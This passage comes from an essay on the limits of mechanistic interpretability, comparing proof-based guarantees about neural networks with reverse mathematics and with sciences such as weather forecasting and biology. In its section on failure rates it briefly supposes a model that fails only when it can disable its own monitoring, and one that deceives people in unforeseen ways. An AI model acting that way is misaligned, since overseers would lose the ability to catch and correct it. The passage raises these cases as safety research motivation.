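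*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) goes a little further by tracing the weakness of a bound to a particular gap in an explanation. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with a single set of components. The paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof about the network, so nobody has to write a new proof by hand for each model. At each layer, the recipe multiplies the error from the previous layer by the most that the layer could magnify it, then adds the layer's own error. If each layer can at most triple an error and adds 0.1 of its own, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4 after four.

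In practice the errors are too large to prove anything useful about a whole model, though the bounds for single layers of neurons do give some information. Part of the error arises because several components act on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest component accounted for only about 30% of the total at a typical neuron. When training penalized such overlaps, that share rose to 80%, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by 20%. Researchers can therefore measure how much the unexplained interactions add to this bound, though a different proof might avoid the problem.

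The nearest thing to a general theory of how much work it takes to establish a claim concerns experiments instead of proofs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask which claims about a network's mechanism a finite number of experiments can establish. The answer depends on which of the possible mechanisms that would make the claim false is hardest to tell apart from the real one. The information distance D is the average evidence that one well-chosen experiment provides against that mechanism. If D is 0, no number of experiments can establish the claim. Otherwise, an experimenter who accepts a probability α of being wrong needs at least log(1/α)/D experiments on average.

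Suppose we claim that a certain set of attention heads carries a model's answer more than 90% of the time. To test this, we replace the heads' activations with those from another prompt and see whether the answer changes to match. If the true rate is 95% and we accept a 5% risk of error, the formula gives a minimum of about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum rises to about 5,200, because a rate closer to 90% is harder to distinguish from it.

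He and colleagues predicted the resources needed to certify such claims before testing them on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and 89% required resources within the predicted range.

One of their results resembles reverse mathematics more closely. They built two small networks that respond identically to every input after a set delay but are organized differently inside, one with loops and the other as a chain. No one can tell the networks apart from the inputs and these responses alone. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Telling them apart therefore requires evidence from inside the network, much as proving the theorem on differential equations requires weak König's lemma.

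But the theory counts experiments and doesn't measure how much of a network someone has to explain. Its certificates can be wrong with probability α, and a certified success rate above 90% still allows exceptions.

### The dangerous remainder

The comparison with logic fails most seriously for those exceptions. Friedman's theorem applies to every Π⁰₂ sentence that WKL₀ proves, so a finitist never has to wonder whether a particular one is an exception. The mathematics that the theorem leaves out can't harm a finitist either, because someone who doesn't accept the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem can avoid using it.

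People can't run only the explained parts of a network without making it much worse, as OpenAI found when it ran GPT-4 on an autoencoder's reconstruction. The unexplained parts run too, and they may contain the behaviour that people fear.

If someone proves that a model behaves correctly on at least 99.99% of uses, it could still fail 100,000 times in a billion uses. Existing guarantees are far weaker, even for toy networks. A guarantee of 95.31% allows about 47 million failures in a billion uses, although the networks it covers would fail only about 800,000 times.

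How much harm the failures do depends on what they are. If they are all spelling mistakes, 100,000 will do little damage. If the model fails only when it has a chance to disable its own monitoring, a single failure might be a disaster. People may also search for inputs that make the model fail and use them repeatedly, which would raise the failure rate above 0.01%.

Developers could also reach the figure of 99.99% by testing, without understanding the network. If the model completes about 30,000 test runs without a failure, and the tests resemble real use, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one use in 10,000. Developers need interpretability most for the cases that such tests miss, and an explanation that is right on average may not cover those cases.

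Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the related argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that much of a model's complexity deals with unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation has to leave these cases out, but they are often where the risks are. In one of their examples, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text.

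Researchers can respond by aiming their partial knowledge at the dangerous behaviour. Suppose a million of the billion uses are requests for help with dangerous pathogens. A proof that the model handles every one of these requests correctly would cover only 0.1% of uses, but it could be more useful than a proof that the model handles 99.99% of all uses correctly, with unknown exceptions. The proof about pathogen requests would also be more like a conservation theorem, because it would have no exceptions within its class. Cheng similarly recommends that researchers narrow the most dangerous blind spots and stop pursuing complete explanations, though with less emphasis on proof. This is sensible advice even if Cheng's argument for impossibility fails.

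However, it is hard to say which requests belong to the class. We can recognize a Π⁰₂ sentence mechanically from its form, but nobody has a similar rule for dangerous requests. The network's features are not yet a reliable guide either. In the most fragile of the GPT-2 layers that Ladner and Althoff attacked, replacing one word with a synonym could change more than half of an autoencoder's 20 strongest features.

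Researchers also have to know what to look for. He et al. certified a mechanism that a model uses to refuse requests, which is relevant to safety. But finding this mechanism does not show that the model will use it whenever it should, or that no other part can override it. The reply is more convincing for dangers that people can already describe than for a model that deceives them in a way nobody has thought of.

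### Forty-five years and a few months

Gödel published his theorems in 1931. Friedman's abstracts on the systems of reverse mathematics appeared in 1976, and Simpson credits the conservation theorem to a personal communication from Friedman in 1977. Simpson's paper came out in 1988, 57 years after Gödel's. AI developers now replace their leading models within months. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and had released Claude Mythos 5.2 by December 2026.

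Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic only five years after Gödel's paper, by adding an assumption. It took logicians much longer to find a large part of mathematics that needed no such assumption. They had no deadline, and first-order arithmetic has not changed since 1936.

An explanation of a network can go out of date even if its design stays the same. A study by He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting points. All six answered between 98.9% and 99.8% of the test questions correctly. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while each of the others needed two. By a stricter test, the number of these heads in one model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training.

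Methods for explaining models stay useful longer than explanations of particular models. Gross and colleagues could use the same proof strategies on all 151 of their networks, though Wu and colleagues got no guarantee for about half of their networks. Researchers can also hand some of the work to AI, as Goodfire did. The short life of a model is therefore a strong objection to spending years explaining it by hand, but a much weaker one to developing methods that can explain each new model automatically.

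### Weather, biology and software

Sciences that study complex systems from the top down may be a better place than logic to look for a reduced aim. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that interpretability follow these sciences. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, they suggest, we might not have needed such a large model. They would rather look for patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control properties such as honesty.

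This is a good argument against expecting a short and complete explanation, and Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 shows how useful a pattern across many neurons can be. But a top-down description is also a compression, so it can leave out the same unusual cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about. Weather forecasting only partly supports their view, because forecasters ignore individual molecules but use equations for heat and moving air that physicists can explain in terms of molecules.

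*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers don't have to choose a single correct level at which to describe a network. Biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and no one level is more truly mechanistic than the others. On this view, the best way to divide a network into parts depends on whether one wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception. Feferman similarly did not single out one trusted base for mathematics, but he could prove how his systems were related. Researchers usually can't yet prove how a high-level description of a network is related to a low-level one.

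Biology can also be a reason for more ambition. Chris Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because people design and build them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Biologists haven't given up, even though their task is harder. Researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with an animal. But the first decade of interpretability has shown that access to every number is only a start, and a model that searches the web and runs programs is no longer a closed system.

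*On AI "Black Boxes"* takes the more pessimistic view that one cannot predict a complex system without doing the work the system would have done. This is too strong as a claim about every prediction, because the compact proofs for lists of 20 numbers bounded a network's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the work of running it on every list. The proofs don't predict each answer, but safety may not always require that. It is still unknown whether anyone can find similar shortcuts for large language models.

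Somani takes software engineering as the example to follow. Engineers can't prove that the web browser Chrome will never crash, but they can prove that particular routines never misuse memory, or that a repair removes one fault without causing others. Somani similarly wants to trace a model's failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism and prove that the change does no harm on a specified set of inputs. This reduced aim is more practical than those drawn from weather or biology, and it requires stating exactly what a guarantee covers, as logicians do. But programmers wrote Chrome in separate parts with known purposes, and a trained network has no such plan. Somani expects that developers may have to redesign parts of the transformer before they can prove much about it.
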